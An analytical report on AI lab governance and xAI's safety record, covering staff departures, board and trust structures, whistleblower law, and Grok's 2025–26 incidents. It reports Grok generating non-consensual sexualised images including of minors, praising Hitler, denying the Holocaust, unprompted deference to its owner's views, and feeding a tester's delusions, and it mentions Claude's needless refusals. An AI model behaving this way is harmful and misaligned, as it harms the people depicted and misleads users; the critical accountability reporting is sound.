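*Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’* (Gold) names three senior xAI staff who announced in early December 2025 that they were leaving. Vincent Stark ran product safety, Norman Mu led the team working on safety in post-training and reasoning, and Alex Chen was responsible for Grok's personality and behaviour. Mu wrote in his farewell post that it had been a privilege to lead the safety team through xAI's first risk framework and first model cards. An anonymous source told Gold that Musk had complained to staff around the same time about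 restrictions on Grok's image generator. That may explain the departures, but the timing alone doesn't show it.

Weeks later, users flooded X with sexualised images that Grok had made of real people. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, xAI then tried to recruit more safety staff, including people to build systems that detect abuse and protect children, and a manager to deal with law enforcement.

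On 10 February 2026, days after xAI's merger with SpaceX, Jimmy Ba, the xAI co-founder who led research and safety, also left. Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, reported that Ba thanked Musk and promised to "stay close as a friend of the team". Ba did not cite safety concerns as a reason for leaving. Six of the company's twelve founders had now left.

Three days later, Field (2026) published the harshest accounts, from two former employees, in *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* One said that "safety is a dead org at xAI", and that the company had let the safety team go and did little to review its models beyond basic filters, such as those for child abuse material. The other said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk saw safety as a form of censorship. Both spoke anonymously, the first for fear of retaliation. Field also noted that the new organisation chart Musk had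 posted did not include a safety team.

These accounts agree, but they may not be independent. Siddiqui and colleagues interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, some of whom may also have spoken to Gold or Field. Later coverage, such as The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, repeated Field's quotations without adding new witnesses. In April xAI published detailed safety results for Grok 4.20, so somebody was testing the model, and "zero safety whatsoever" can't have been literally true for long. It is more believable that xAI had very few safety staff that winter and that they had little influence.

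The departures are also weaker evidence than they would be at a stable company. In March, Musk said he was rebuilding xAI from the ground up (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*). The Information later counted more than 50 researchers and engineers on Grok who had resigned or lost their jobs since February, and by then every co-founder except Musk had left. When so many people leave, some will be safety staff even if safety is not the reason. It matters more whether xAI replaced the safety staff who left.

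### Devin Kim's lawsuit

The most detailed account from a named person came in June 2026, when Devin Kim, a former Grok engineer, sued xAI and SpaceX. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports his claim that xAI fired him in September 2025 for complaining about safety, shortly before he was due to present his concerns to the company's leaders. By the time he sued, he had become president of the Center for AI Safety, whose director had advised xAI.

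Kim blames Ba rather than Musk. TechCrunch's *xAI fired an engineer who raised alarms about Grok safety* (2026) reports his claims that Musk ordered proper safety testing, and that Ba ignored those orders and once told Kim "AI will kill us all anyway". Kim also alleges that in about August 2025 Ba misrepresented a coding model, which the complaint calls Grok Code 1, to avoid tests that EU law required, and that Musk had to step in. This is presumably Grok Code Fast 1, which xAI released that month even though it exceeded the company's own limit on dishonesty.

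These are allegations, and Kim is seeking damages. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to TechCrunch, which also asked Ba for comment. Still, a named plaintiff risks more by making things up than an anonymous source does, because the company's lawyers can question him under oath.

Kim describes Musk very differently from how Field's sources did, but both accounts could be partly right. Kim left in September 2025, while at least one of Field's sources stayed into 2026. Musk may also care about weapons and legal duties while disliking limits on what Grok will say or draw. If Kim is right about Ba, the departure of xAI's head of safety may have removed an obstacle to safety work. In that case, outsiders who only count departures of people with "safety" in their job descriptions would mistake it for a loss to safety work.

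### What changed later in 2026

In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI, based on evidence collected up to 3 June. The institute had also sent companies a survey that asked about their safety teams. Five companies answered, but xAI did not, passing up an easy chance to describe any team it had. An outsider can't conclude from this that xAI had no safety team.

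SpaceX has since advertised for an engineer to work on the safety of Grok's image and video tools (SpaceX's *Software Engineer, Imagine Safety*). When xAI launched Grok 4.7 in September, it claimed the model was better at resisting malicious requests about biology and hacking. Both are signs of work on misuse by customers. There is less evidence that xAI has rebuilt a team to study whether its models might deceive people or resist control, the subject of the 2025 alignment advert.

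### "Everyone's job is safety"

Musk responded to the reports in February by rejecting the idea of a safety department. According to Cryptorank's *Everyone's job is safety*, he wrote on X that safety was everyone's job, and that Tesla and SpaceX made the safest cars and rockets without a large, separate safety department. He argued that such departments are often "fake" and exist to reassure outsiders.

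A company can hire a safety team, put it on its website and ignore it, as a lab that used safety only for branding would. Engineers who design a product with safety in mind may also prevent problems that a separate team would find too late.

But regulators also oversee safety at SpaceX and Tesla, which weakens his examples. SpaceX needs a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration to launch a rocket, and a federal regulator can order Tesla to recall its cars. xAI needed no comparable licence to release Grok 4, so it matters more that somebody inside the company can object to a model. If safety really was everyone's job at xAI, Kim's complaint was part of his job.

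A lab's claim about the share of its staff who work on safety is impossible to check, and any lab can make one. Safe Superintelligence, for example, could report that 100% of its staff work on safety, because its founders describe safety as part of their only product.

### Why the share of staff is a poor measure

Outsiders often want to know what share of a lab's staff works on safety, because a team of ten is a sixth of a company of 60 but only 0.2% of one of 5,000. That share depends heavily on who is counted as staff. *Grok-maker xAI loses another co-founder* reports that xAI's headcount once included 900 "AI tutors", who rate and label Grok's answers, and that the company reportedly laid off about 500 of them in September 2025. The example below uses those figures and a safety team of three, and assumes that xAI had 300 other employees throughout.

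| Way of counting | Safety staff | Total staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, before the layoffs | 3 | 1,200 | 0.25% |
| Everyone, after the layoffs | 3 | 700 | 0.43% |
| Everyone except tutors | 3 | 300 | 1% |
| Before the layoffs, counting 100 tutors who rate harmful answers as safety staff | 103 | 1,200 | 8.6% |

The safety team's share of staff rises by about 70% when the tutors leave, although nobody has joined the team. Who counts as safety staff affects the share even more. Content moderators, security engineers and researchers studying deception all make a model safer in some sense, but a lab could have hundreds of content moderators and nobody studying deception.

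Hiring safety staff also costs these companies little. Ten people at the top of xAI's advertised pay range would cost $4.4 million a year, about 0.02% of the $20 billion the company raised in January 2026. Letting safety staff delay a product would cost a company more.

### Who can stop a release

Extra safety staff achieve little if nobody has to act on what they find. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab has 50 safety staff who would find a serious flaw in a model 90% of the time, but its executives act on their warnings only a third of the time. The lab then stops 30% of its seriously flawed releases. A rival with three safety staff who find only half of such flaws, but can block a release themselves, stops 50%. The larger team would stop a greater share only if executives acted on its warnings more than about 56% of the time. Someone with the power to block releases would still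 need testers to find the flaws.

Even the older labs have weak checks on their executives' power to release models. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI end its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group, and finds it unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives. At xAI, one of Field's anonymous sources said that staff used a company-wide group chat that included Musk to make many decisions about what to ship. Few employees would want to hold up a launch in front of the owner, though in principle anyone in such a chat could object.

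Reflection's advert is unusual because it at least describes a gatekeeper. The company could tell readers much more by naming the person, saying whether the chief executive can overrule them, and reporting any release they delay.

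## Corporate structure and who can overrule the founders

If a chief executive overrules the person who approves releases, usually only the board of directors can overrule the chief executive. Shareholders elect most boards, so whether anyone can overrule a lab's founders depends on the company's charter and on who controls the shareholder votes.

### What a public benefit corporation has to do

Directors of an ordinary company in Delaware, where many American start-ups incorporate, work for the financial benefit of its shareholders. Under the Delaware Code's subchapter *Public Benefit Corporations*, a company can instead choose a structure in which directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company materially affects and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock-market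 listing, states its public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity gains from it in the long run.

The benefit corporation form mainly lets directors turn money down. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates this with Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than the company seemed to be worth that the directors would have breached their duty by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run it. Directors of a benefit corporation could have weighed that objection against the price.

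But the law doesn't require directors to turn money down. They meet their duty if a decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest and not so bad that nobody of sound judgement would approve it. A board that read a worrying test report would meet this standard if it delayed the model, and probably also if it released the model anyway.

A Delaware court first ruled on the duties of public benefit corporation directors on 29 July 2026, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026). A privately held public benefit corporation raised capital it needed from two existing investors, on terms that would increase their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued the directors who had negotiated the deal, arguing that they had not properly looked for a better offer. The judge dismissed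 the claims, holding that the directors' purpose was not simply to get the best price, because they had other interests to balance.

Only shareholders can sue over how a benefit corporation balances competing interests, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Investors valued Thinking Machines, a private company, at $12 billion in July 2025, so a 2% stake would be worth $240 million. Members of the public who feared a catastrophe could not sue on this ground. A benefit corporation must report on its public benefit every two years, but only to its shareholders unless its own rules require more.

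Since July 2020, a Delaware public benefit corporation has been able to drop that status with a simple majority of shareholder votes, rather than the two-thirds required before (Faegre Drinker's *New Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law* (2020)). A company can require a larger majority, but if it doesn't, a founder who controls the board and most of the votes can end the commitment. Benefit status alone is therefore weak evidence of a lab's motives.

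### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic went further by giving power over its board to an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. The Trust has five seats for trustees with no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes it as a "purpose trust", whose trustees must pursue the company's mission rather than look after particular beneficiaries. The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major decisions. According to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), these include transferring a sufficiently capable model.

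When Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, it kept the trust and added a special share for its founders. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described the five classes of shares before the listing.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | At most 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
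| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the other three directors | No |
| T (one share) | The trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

Amodei owns only about 2% of Anthropic, as The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* noted, so without special votes other shareholders could easily outvote him. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to use their share, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share lapses if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the group for 90 days.

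The trust has less power than its four seats suggest. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to Anthropic's filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. To stop a dangerous release, they would have to persuade or replace the directors they had chosen, and their directors would then have to overrule Amodei. It is also unclear whether the question would reach the board. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar interviewed for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), had seen no explicit rule giving the board the final say on releasing a model.

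The trust can also lose its board majority when a seat is empty. Jay Kreps, one of the four directors it had chosen, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and Amodei could break a tie. The trust had appointed another of its directors, Vas Narasimhan, only in April, so it had probably filled all four seats for just a few weeks. Directors may rarely split along those lines, but a safeguard meant for a crisis should not depend on their agreement.

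Critics have long worried that shareholders could get rid of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that a large enough majority could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and that Anthropic had not published the details. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the October filing that the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust. That is harder than if the founders could do it alone, but employees also own shares and could lose money from a long delay.

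Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. The four trustees in October were the head of a health charity, the head of a national-security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They may be good at choosing directors, their main job, but they would probably need help to judge whether a model was dangerous. The founders helped choose the first trustees, and existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic. Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

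The trust did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its pause commitment in February 2026, though the trustees may have agreed with the change. The trust's influence could grow later, because the founders' share will lapse when enough of them leave and the trust's share has no end date.

OpenAI's board used its legal power to remove Altman in November 2023. He returned four days later, after staff revolted and investors applied pressure, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust had prompted the removal, not concerns about safety. But a board acting for safety reasons could have met the same resistance.

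OpenAI now has a stronger arrangement on paper. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, its safety committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own thresholds. The agreement gives the attorney general some way to enforce the arrangement, whereas benefit-corporation law relies on shareholders. But Altman, or someone acting for him, still usually decides whether to release a model.

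### xAI's legal status and its mergers

xAI also began as a benefit corporation, in Nevada, with the aim of having a "material positive impact on society and the environment". That is much vaguer than Anthropic's purpose. Nevada's reporting rules were stricter than Delaware's, however. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* explains that xAI had to have an outsider assess its impact every year and publish a report. It never published one, according to a summary of CNBC's reporting on Dailymotion.

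xAI gave up the status on 9 May 2024, 14 months after its founding and 12 days before it signed the Seoul commitments. It made no announcement. CNBC reported the change more than a year later from state records, as MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* recounts. As late as May 2025, Musk's lawyer was still calling xAI a benefit corporation in court filings against OpenAI, which Musk was suing for abandoning its own mission.

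Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the group that found the records, accused xAI of using the status for publicity. That is plausible, because xAI benefited from the status while recruiting and seeking its first big investments, then dropped it without announcing it. Dropping it probably had little practical effect on safety, since the status had given outsiders so little power. The change is better evidence of how xAI treats its promises, although the company has not explained its reasons and may have had a routine legal one.

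Musk then merged xAI with his social network X in March 2025, and his company SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. Musk presented the second deal as a step towards data centres in space, while sceptics told Nolan that it also met xAI's need for capital. In the year before, xAI had lost its general counsel and its chief financial officer, who are among the executives best placed to tell an owner that he can't do something.

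Elon Musk remained in charge of xAI through both mergers. The SpaceX deal made xAI less dependent on outside investors who cared only about AI. It also made Grok one part of a company that launches rockets and sells satellite internet, so a shareholder worried about Grok's safety would have to weigh that concern against the rest of SpaceX's business.

### The other new labs

Thinking Machines is a public benefit corporation, but The Information reported in 2025 that Murati's vote on its board outweighed those of all the other directors combined. That would let her release a model even if they all wanted to delay it. The Information also reported that the founders' shares carried 100 times as many votes as ordinary shares. At that ratio, founders with 1% of the shares would have just over half of the votes (100 out of 199).

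Murati briefly replaced Altman as OpenAI's chief executive when its board removed him. Her reported voting rights at her own company would make it almost impossible for its board to remove her. That could protect a careful founder from investors who want to move faster, but it leaves the other directors with an advisory role. The company's status as a benefit corporation therefore mostly means that she may put safety ahead of profit if she wants to.

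Sutskever was one of the OpenAI directors who removed Altman in 2023, yet the founding statement of the company he later co-founded, Safe Superintelligence, does not mention benefit corporation status, a trust or anyone who could overrule the founders. The omission is surprising because the company hopes to build something much more powerful than OpenAI had in 2023.

Reflection's openness gives outsiders no say in whether the company should release a model. Mistral is a *société par actions simplifiée*, a French type of private company whose owners can write most of the rules on voting and management. In September 2025, the chip-equipment maker ASML took a stake of about 11% in Mistral and a seat on its strategic committee.

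### Pressure from investors and suppliers

Investors without votes can still influence a lab that needs their money. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, but Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. If holding back a model made Anthropic miss a target, it could lose funding as well as sales.

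Contracts for computing power create similar pressure. In 2023, Anthropic promised to manage its finances so it could afford to pause. By Mowshowitz's count, it had committed roughly $800 billion to computing power by October 2026, about six times the $131 billion it had on hand. The payments are presumably spread over years and the business brings in cash, so Anthropic could afford a six-week delay, but a pause of a year or two would be much harder.

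Nvidia has invested in five of the six labs, all but DeepSeek, and sells the chips that most of them train on. It earns more when labs train larger models sooner. It may never interfere in their decisions, but it is unlikely to press them to slow down.

Reflection rents computing power from SpaceX, which owns xAI, so a competitor's parent company has some influence over how fast Reflection can train its next model. That influence isn't necessarily bad for safety, since a supplier could also refuse to serve a lab it thought reckless. But a lab usually pays for a rented cluster even when it isn't training anything, which makes it expensive to stop training.

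### Does founder control protect safety?

This kind of pressure is the best argument for letting founders keep control. A founder who can't be voted out can delay a model even if every investor objects. Anthropic's founders announced their six-week delay 11 days after the company went public. The share price rose, so they did not need their special votes to stay in charge, but they might need them for a longer delay.

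The same votes would protect a founder who ignored safety. Safety can then depend heavily on one person's views, as the conflicting accounts of Musk's attitude to it suggest. If he cares about some risks and not others, nobody at xAI can make him take the others seriously.

This example uses invented numbers to compare the options. Suppose a careful founder would hold back a dangerous model 80% of the time and a careless founder would do so 10% of the time. Investors, or an independent body that made its own decisions, would hold it back 30% of the time under either founder.

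| Who can hold back the model | With a careful founder | With a careless founder | Average if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors only | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Founder only | 80% | 10% | 45% |
| Founder or independent body | 86% | 37% | 62% |

On these figures, founder control is better than investor control if the chance that the founder is careful is above about 29%. Giving an independent body a veto as well is better still, though it would also hold back some harmless models.

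Special voting shares are poor evidence of whether a lab's founders are careful, because careful and careless founders both like being in charge. Such shares are also common. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares, according to figures Lichtenberg cites. Giving somebody else a veto is better evidence of care, because a careless founder would expect the veto to get in the way more often. Anthropic's founders have partly done this by letting the trust choose most of the board, but they kept a way to overrule it with their employees' help.

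### Protection for whistleblowers

When nobody inside a company can overrule its founder, staff who report a danger to the authorities may be the only remaining check. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected such staff if they work for a developer of frontier models on the risk of critical safety incidents. The developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law, to state or federal authorities or to managers who can act on it. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, and must show the reports to their directors at least every three months.

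SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage these risks. An engineer on another team who noticed something alarming might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law covers reports of suspected illegal conduct, and a model can be dangerous without breaking any law. SB 53 also came too late to protect Devin Kim, the Grok engineer who sued xAI over his dismissal in September 2025. The new rules would clearly protect very few employees at a lab with only two or three people working on major harms, as xAI reportedly had for most of that year.

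The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. French law also protects people who report a threat to the public interest even if no rule has been broken, so Mistral's staff have some protection whatever the company's own policy is.

Companies' whistleblower policies still matter, because staff need to know whom to tell and whether they can trust that person. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute sent nine companies 16 questions about their policies, and xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek did not answer. It gave those three an F for governance and accountability and Anthropic a B, though the grade also covers company structure. It urged DeepSeek to set up and publicise a whistleblower policy. The institute thought Meta's policy was reasonable on paper, but found that Meta had undermined it by enforcing an agreement that stopped a person from criticising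 the company.

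## How Grok behaved in public use, 2025 to 2026

The behaviour of a model that millions of people use is more direct evidence of how carefully a lab will treat the public than the lab's charter, staff or test results. There is much more of this evidence for xAI than for the other new labs. Grok has an account on X, where anyone can tag it in a post and everyone can read the answer.

Much of what Grok writes depends on its system prompt, the standing instructions that xAI puts before every conversation. An engineer can edit the prompt in minutes without retraining the model, so a change can quickly fix the chatbot's behavior or cause new problems.

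### Four incidents in 2025

In February 2025, users who asked Grok 3 about misinformation on X found a line in its prompt instructing it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's co-founders, blamed an employee hired from OpenAI who had made the change without asking anyone. xAI quickly removed the line, but this did not fix the process that had let one employee change the prompt.

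On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who had asked about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, bypassing the company's review process. This time it promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

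xAI kept the first promise, and outsiders could therefore see in early July that it had told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks about people's surnames. xAI deleted posts, removed the instruction and apologised four days later. It said that a code update had accidentally brought back some old instructions, including one to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, so Grok had echoed extremists. Musk said Grok had been too eager to please its users.

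The old instructions were active for about 16 hours, even though xAI had promised round-the-clock monitoring two months earlier. xAI did not blame a rogue employee this time, so either nobody reviewed the update or the reviewers missed what it would do. Publishing the prompts could not help much either, because xAI didn't know it was using the old instructions and so could hardly have published them.

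xAI launched Grok 4 the next day. Users soon noticed that when they asked for its view on a contested subject, it sometimes searched X for Musk's opinion first. Willison, the software developer, reproduced this by asking which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. He found no instruction to consult Musk, and guessed that the model had worked out who owned the company and drawn its own conclusion. xAI gave much the same explanation a few days later and told Grok to rely on its own analysis.

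That fix worked only partly. In November 2025 Grok told users that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, which Musk blamed on "adversarial prompting". The same month, it claimed in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had been for disinfection. These failures may have had different causes from the ones in July, but xAI had fixed particular faults without making Grok reliable about Musk or the Holocaust.

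### The flood of sexualised images

In August 2025 xAI launched a "spicy" mode for making sexual images and videos. People were already asking Grok's account on X to undress women in photographs. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, traces the practice to June or July 2025 in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026).

The practice grew quickly from 31 December, when Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine. Their New York Times team ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, one to find women and one to detect sexual content, and checked a selection by hand.

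Other groups used different methods. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk sued in 2023, classified a random sample and scaled up the results. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports its findings. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) covers both images and the requests behind them. The Guardian reported on a doctoral researcher in Dublin who read roughly 500 posts.

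| Who counted | Sample | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 525,000 images | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 images | Sexualised images of anyone | 65%, or about 3 million of 4.6 million |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 images | People in minimal clothing | 53% |
| Dublin researcher | About 500 posts | Requests to alter the clothing of real women or minors without consent | Nearly three-quarters |

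These figures all show that the problem was enormous, but they measure different things. The Center for Countering Digital Hate counted images of anyone in underwear or swimwear, so its 3 million could include images of invented people and of users who had asked for pictures of themselves. The Dublin researcher's sample is much smaller, but it is closer to the real complaint, which is about consent.

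The Center for Countering Digital Hate found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000. Even the lowest plausible total is appalling, but this figure needs more care than the others. Sampling error could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, even if the group classified every image correctly. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, calls this "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, but 23,000 is a central estimate, and some of the images may not meet the legal definition. AI Forensics' figure of 2% measures something else, because it covers everyone an AI model classified as looking 18 or younger, whether or not the image was sexual.

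X first responded publicly by warning that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, in an early January post quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On 8 January X restricted image-making on the network to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. A week later X said that Grok's account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing.

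The new limits only partly worked. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that the limits did not cover Grok's app or website. Common Sense Media's testers could still make revealing deepfakes with a free account. According to Claims Journal's *Musk’s SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker’s Over Grok Images Suit* (2026), Reuters found in early February that Grok still made sexualised images even when users told it that the people shown had not consented.

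In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered an investigation that found explicit images still on the platform. The large counts all date from January, so it is unclear how many such images Grok has made since.

### What Common Sense Media found

Common Sense Media tested Grok from November 2025, before the flood of images, to 22 January 2026. Its testers used accounts for ages 13 to 17 on the app, the website and X, with free and paid plans and the app's Kids Mode on and off. They avoided elaborate jailbreaks that most teenagers wouldn't know.

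Testers rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable", and gave it the same rating on seven of eight principles. The website did not ask for a user's age, and the app accepted any age the user entered. Even in Kids Mode, testers could generate sexualised images. In long conversations, a red panda companion meant for teenagers took on the voices of adult characters and engaged in erotic role-play.

Some other failures involved mental health, diet and exercise. When a tester described hearing voices, Grok invented a government surveillance scheme involving "smart drywall" instead of suggesting help. It also encouraged a tester who described a very restrictive diet combined with intense exercise. Grok's account on X had weaker limits than its app, even though the account spread its answers more widely.

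The assessment relies mostly on examples, so readers can't tell how often an ordinary teenager would encounter these failures. Common Sense Media also judges products by whether they suit children, a standard a chatbot for adults could fail without being dangerous to adults. But xAI accepted users from the age of 13 and offered a mode for children, so it is fair to test whether that mode worked.

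### Investigations and lawsuits

Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, began investigating X in January 2026. By October it was deciding whether X had done enough to protect people from illegal content, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Ofcom had already found that some users who had not verified their age could reach pornography on X, and said the company had since changed its systems. Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

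The European Commission's investigation was still open on 3 December. Vergnolle, who has studied X's legal duties, found that none of its three annual risk reports to the EU assessed Grok, although Grok was part of the site. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The Commission did fine X €120 million in late 2025, but for earlier breaches. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the case concerned X's misleading blue checkmarks and that the US Justice Department supports X's appeal.

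In France, police searched X's Paris office in February as part of a criminal investigation that covers sexualised deepfakes and Grok's Holocaust denial, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). Musk did not appear for questioning in April. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reported in May that investigating judges had taken over the case and that the prosecutor wanted them to place Musk and xAI under formal investigation.

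American states have sued over Grok under consumer law. Virginia and Oregon filed on 23 November, and *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children* (Willis, 2026) reported a third case on 1 December. Virginia and Oregon accuse Musk's AI companies of misleading people about Grok's safeguards. Oregon also argues that offering Grok with such weak safeguards was itself unlawful (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). In California, a federal judge has refused to pause a proposed class action by women whom users had depicted in sexual situations (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*).

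xAI, which has since renamed itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, blames "bad actors". In a statement to Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, it called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and said that it had tightened its protections promptly. In July it sued one user, whom it accused of getting round Grok's safeguards to make child sexual abuse material.

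The company's most detailed defence so far is in a case that Jess Asato, a British MP, brought over sexualised images of her. Its lawyers argue that the images it left online could not breach her privacy because reasonable people would recognise them as fictitious. They also argue that the company did not decide what users asked for. In reply to the second argument, Asato says the company has admitted rewriting users' requests to add graphic details of its own.

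### Accident, policy or misuse

The incidents of February, May and July 2025 were mainly failures to control changes to Grok's instructions. Companies have known for decades how to prevent such mistakes in ordinary software. A second person approves each change, an automatic test checks its effects, and a few users try it before everyone gets it. xAI had a review process by May, but one person could bypass it. The process should have been better by July, after xAI had made two public promises or corrections within five months.

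The sexualised images resulted largely from policy. xAI advertised a mode for sexual content, and Musk publicly joined in as the trend took off. Virginia says that Grok's published instructions were to "assume good intent" and not to treat words such as "teenage" as necessarily meaning that someone was underage. It also argues that most major developers prevented their products from making sexualised images. According to Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026), New Mexico alleges that employees and testers had repeatedly warned the company, though the state's announcement does not date the warnings. No court has tested these claims yet, and the Virginia and Oregon complaints draw heavily on press reports.

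Users misused Grok, many of them deliberately. The Dublin researcher found them coaching one another on prompts. But their responsibility doesn't reduce xAI's by much, because the misuse was easy to predict. Grok had been publicly generating images that undressed people for about six months before the surge. The drop in these images after 8 January also shows that xAI could have reduced them sooner.

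Grok 4's habit of consulting Musk's views fits none of these explanations, because by xAI's account nobody had told the model to do it and no user had tricked it. Its reasoning produced an unwanted conclusion about whose views it should represent. xAI apparently did not catch this before launch, although a one-line question was enough to reveal it. The habit was fairly harmless, but of these incidents it most resembles what alignment researchers worry about.

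### Musk's case against restrictions

Musk thinks restrictions can themselves be dangerous. He has long argued that training an AI to be politically correct means training it to lie, and he likes to cite HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills its crew after its makers order it to hide the purpose of the mission. On this view, an AI that always seeks the truth is safer. When British ministers threatened action against X in January 2026, he accused them of wanting an excuse for censorship.

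The argument has some merit. A model that learns to say false things when the truth is awkward might also learn to deceive its developers. Refusals can block harmless requests, as Claude's many needless refusals in the FORTRESS test showed. A government that can make a chatbot refuse to produce indecent pictures could also try to make it refuse to criticise ministers.

But a chatbot can refuse a request without lying. Declining to undress someone in a photograph tells nobody anything false, whereas complying creates a false picture of a real person. Grok also failed at truth-seeking when it ignored sources critical of Musk, looked up his opinions and denied the Holocaust. xAI trains Grok to refuse questions about biological weapons, so the company accepts that some restrictions are worth having.

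Musk's companies have also gone to court over such limits. Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a federal judge refused to block a Minnesota law that xAI had opposed, which targets sexually explicit AI deepfakes. Together with spicy mode, the lawsuit suggests that xAI's permissiveness is a settled preference rather than an oversight, though a company can oppose a badly written law without approving of what it bans.

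### Whether Grok is worse or only easier to see

Most chatbots answer in private, so outsiders usually see a bad answer only if a user shares it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two chatbots each give 50 million answers a day and that one in a million is appalling, so each produces 50 appalling answers a day. If all of the first chatbot's answers are public, but users share only 1% of the second's appalling ones, outsiders will see 50 a day from the first and one every two days from the second. Counting the appalling answers that outsiders see would make the first look 100 times worse, even though the two are equally bad.

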